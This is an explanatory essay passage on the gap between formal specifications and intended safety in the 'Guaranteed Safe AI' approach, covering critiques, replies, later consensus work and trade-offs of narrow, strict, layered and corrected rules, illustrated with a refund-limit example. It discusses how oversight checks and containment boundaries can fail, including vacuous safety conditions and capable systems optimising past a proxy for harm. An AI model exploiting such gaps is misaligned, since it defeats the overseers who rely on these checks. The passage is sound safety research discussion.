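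"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in every context. The ordinary-language policy with an AI interpreter is level 2. The $500 rule is level 3 because it is written by hand and covers a limited property. The paper doesn't claim to have a method for reaching level 7. It argues that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable proxy for it may work in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. A specification for such a system may therefore have to be highly accurate.

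They treat errors in the world model more precisely. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, that is about 90% over 1,000 steps. The calculation has no term for a specification that is wrong from the start. They suggest a distribution over several specifications, which would represent uncertainty about which candidate is right but not the possibility that all of them are wrong.

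Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argued that proofs apply only to simplified representations of the world. He pointed out that when engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, the guarantee covered the program's internal design but not whether the craft would land. He did not expect to see DNA synthesis machines proven safe or chatbots proven never to misinform.

Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Much of the reply concerns the world model, which she says can be accurate without being exact, like a forecast that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. On the specification, she makes four points:

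- Engineers do not have to formalise human preferences as a whole. They can specify which states a particular system must avoid.
- A verifier can check an easier property, such as whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety.
- AI tools can suggest counterexamples and surprising consequences of a draft specification.
- Most other approaches to AI safety face the same gap, and a formal specification at least lets people read and criticise the rule.

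The CLEVER audit supports her third point, since AI agents found the errors human experts had made. Her second point mostly shifts the problem, because someone still has to specify which states are safe for the backup controller to return to. Her fourth point is a fair reply to anyone who prefers another method, but it does not reduce the gap.

Ammann's example of DNA synthesis illustrates the benefits and limits of the first point. According to the reply, the critics assume that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole human body. She proposes a narrower test of whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. She accepts that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The test covers only infection, so a sequence that passes could still do harm in another way.

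Dickson doubts guarantees about broad notions such as harm and misinformation, and Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor target because formally specifying their safety seems intractable. She recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. They still disagree about how much danger such narrow guarantees would remove, and how soon AI could help people write good models and specifications.

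Later work has kept the approach while stating its limits more openly. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It lists guaranteed safety by design as one programme among many, and defines it as a guarantee that a system meets its specification. It treats validating the specification as a separate problem, and calls for scalable ways to find loopholes, including attacks on the specification instead of the finished system.

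*Containment Verification* (2026) limits the guarantee to the actions an AI system takes through a verified boundary, whatever the system's goals. It excludes properties such as truthfulness because checking them would require interpreting the system's output. It also reports that a specification can pass every check while a safety condition is vacuous, leaving the running system unmonitored, and proposes adding a check for vacuity.

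### Ways of shrinking the gap, and what they cost

The simplest approach is to guarantee less. "Never pay a refund to an account that did not make the purchase" is easier to specify correctly than "never treat a customer unfairly", because it leaves people fewer hard cases to settle. But nothing outside the narrow rule is guaranteed, and a rule can become so narrow that it no longer covers the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. This property is clear and useful, but it does not protect against a stolen password.

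The company could also make its rule stricter than it needs to be. Suppose it allows each customer one refund a day, of at most $500. In 10,000 customer-days, 200 involve more than one refund, and ten of those exceed the limit without approval. The strict rule stops all ten, but it also interferes with 190 days on which the customer was entitled to the money. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome is. In an illustration, Besanson assigns a penalty of one to a wrongly blocked action, five to a referral to a person and 100 to a missed violation. With these penalties, blocking every second refund totals 190, while doing nothing and referring all 200 days to the manager each total 1,000. Blocking has the lowest total, but only because the penalty for wrongly refusing a customer is small. The company's own figures would have to come from someone who knows what it values, so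 they can be wrong in the same way as φ.

Making a rule stricter does not help when inaction is dangerous. At Warsaw, the rule that kept the reversers shut was deliberately strict, and the aircraft used up runway while they stayed shut. A designer can err on the safe side only if the same side is safer in every situation that matters.

Extra layers can greatly reduce the gap if they fail independently. If one unwanted refund per 1,000 customer-days gets past the first rule, and a second rule misses one in 100 of those, one per 100,000 customer-days gets past both. But if both rules come from the same badly worded memo, the second might miss half of what the first misses, letting through one per 2,000 customer-days. The company would do better with a different kind of second rule, such as an alarm when several refunds go to the same bank account. This could catch a customer with two accounts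 at the shop, whom a stricter limit per account would miss. Each layer also adds false alarms. Two layers that each wrongly block 2% of acceptable actions will together block almost 4% if they err independently. Layers that refer cases to people instead add review work. Besanson's simulated enforcer referred about 160 of every 1,000 orders, which would take 16 hours to review at six minutes each.

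When the engineer cannot tell which reading of a policy is right, she can enforce several at once and allow an action only if every reading allows it. For candidates φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, the enforced rule is φ₁ ∩ φ₂ ∩ φ₃. This rule lies inside I if at least one candidate does, so she no longer has to pick the right one. For the three readings of the refund limit, per call, per calendar day and per 24 hours, the combined rule is the same as the 24-hour limit, because any refunds within that limit also satisfy the other two. But it still misses the customer with two accounts. If the readings differ more, the combined rule may block most useful work or be impossible to satisfy.

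A less strict version assigns each reading a probability and blocks an action when the total probability of the readings that forbid it is above a cutoff. Suppose the engineer gives the 24-hour reading a probability of 20%, and a customer asks for a $300 refund at 23:00 and another at 01:00. Only the 24-hour reading forbids the second refund, so a cutoff of 10% blocks it and a cutoff of 25% allows it. The engineer has to justify both the probabilities and the cutoff.

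Finally, the company can correct the rule after something goes wrong. This is the only one of these methods that responds to cases nobody imagined, and spacecraft operators rely on it for requirements they discover in flight. It works worst when harm is irreversible, because the correction comes too late for the first victims. If people notice one violation in ten, the company should expect about ten violations by the time it notices the first. Someone then has to act on the report. The A320's stall protection had prevented a flare in 1999, and a Learjet 60 had produced unwanted forward thrust in 2001, yet both designs were still in service when the later accidents happened. Each correction can also introduce a new error, and the 3,000 clean days that the manager judged under the old rule are not a random sample of days under the new one.
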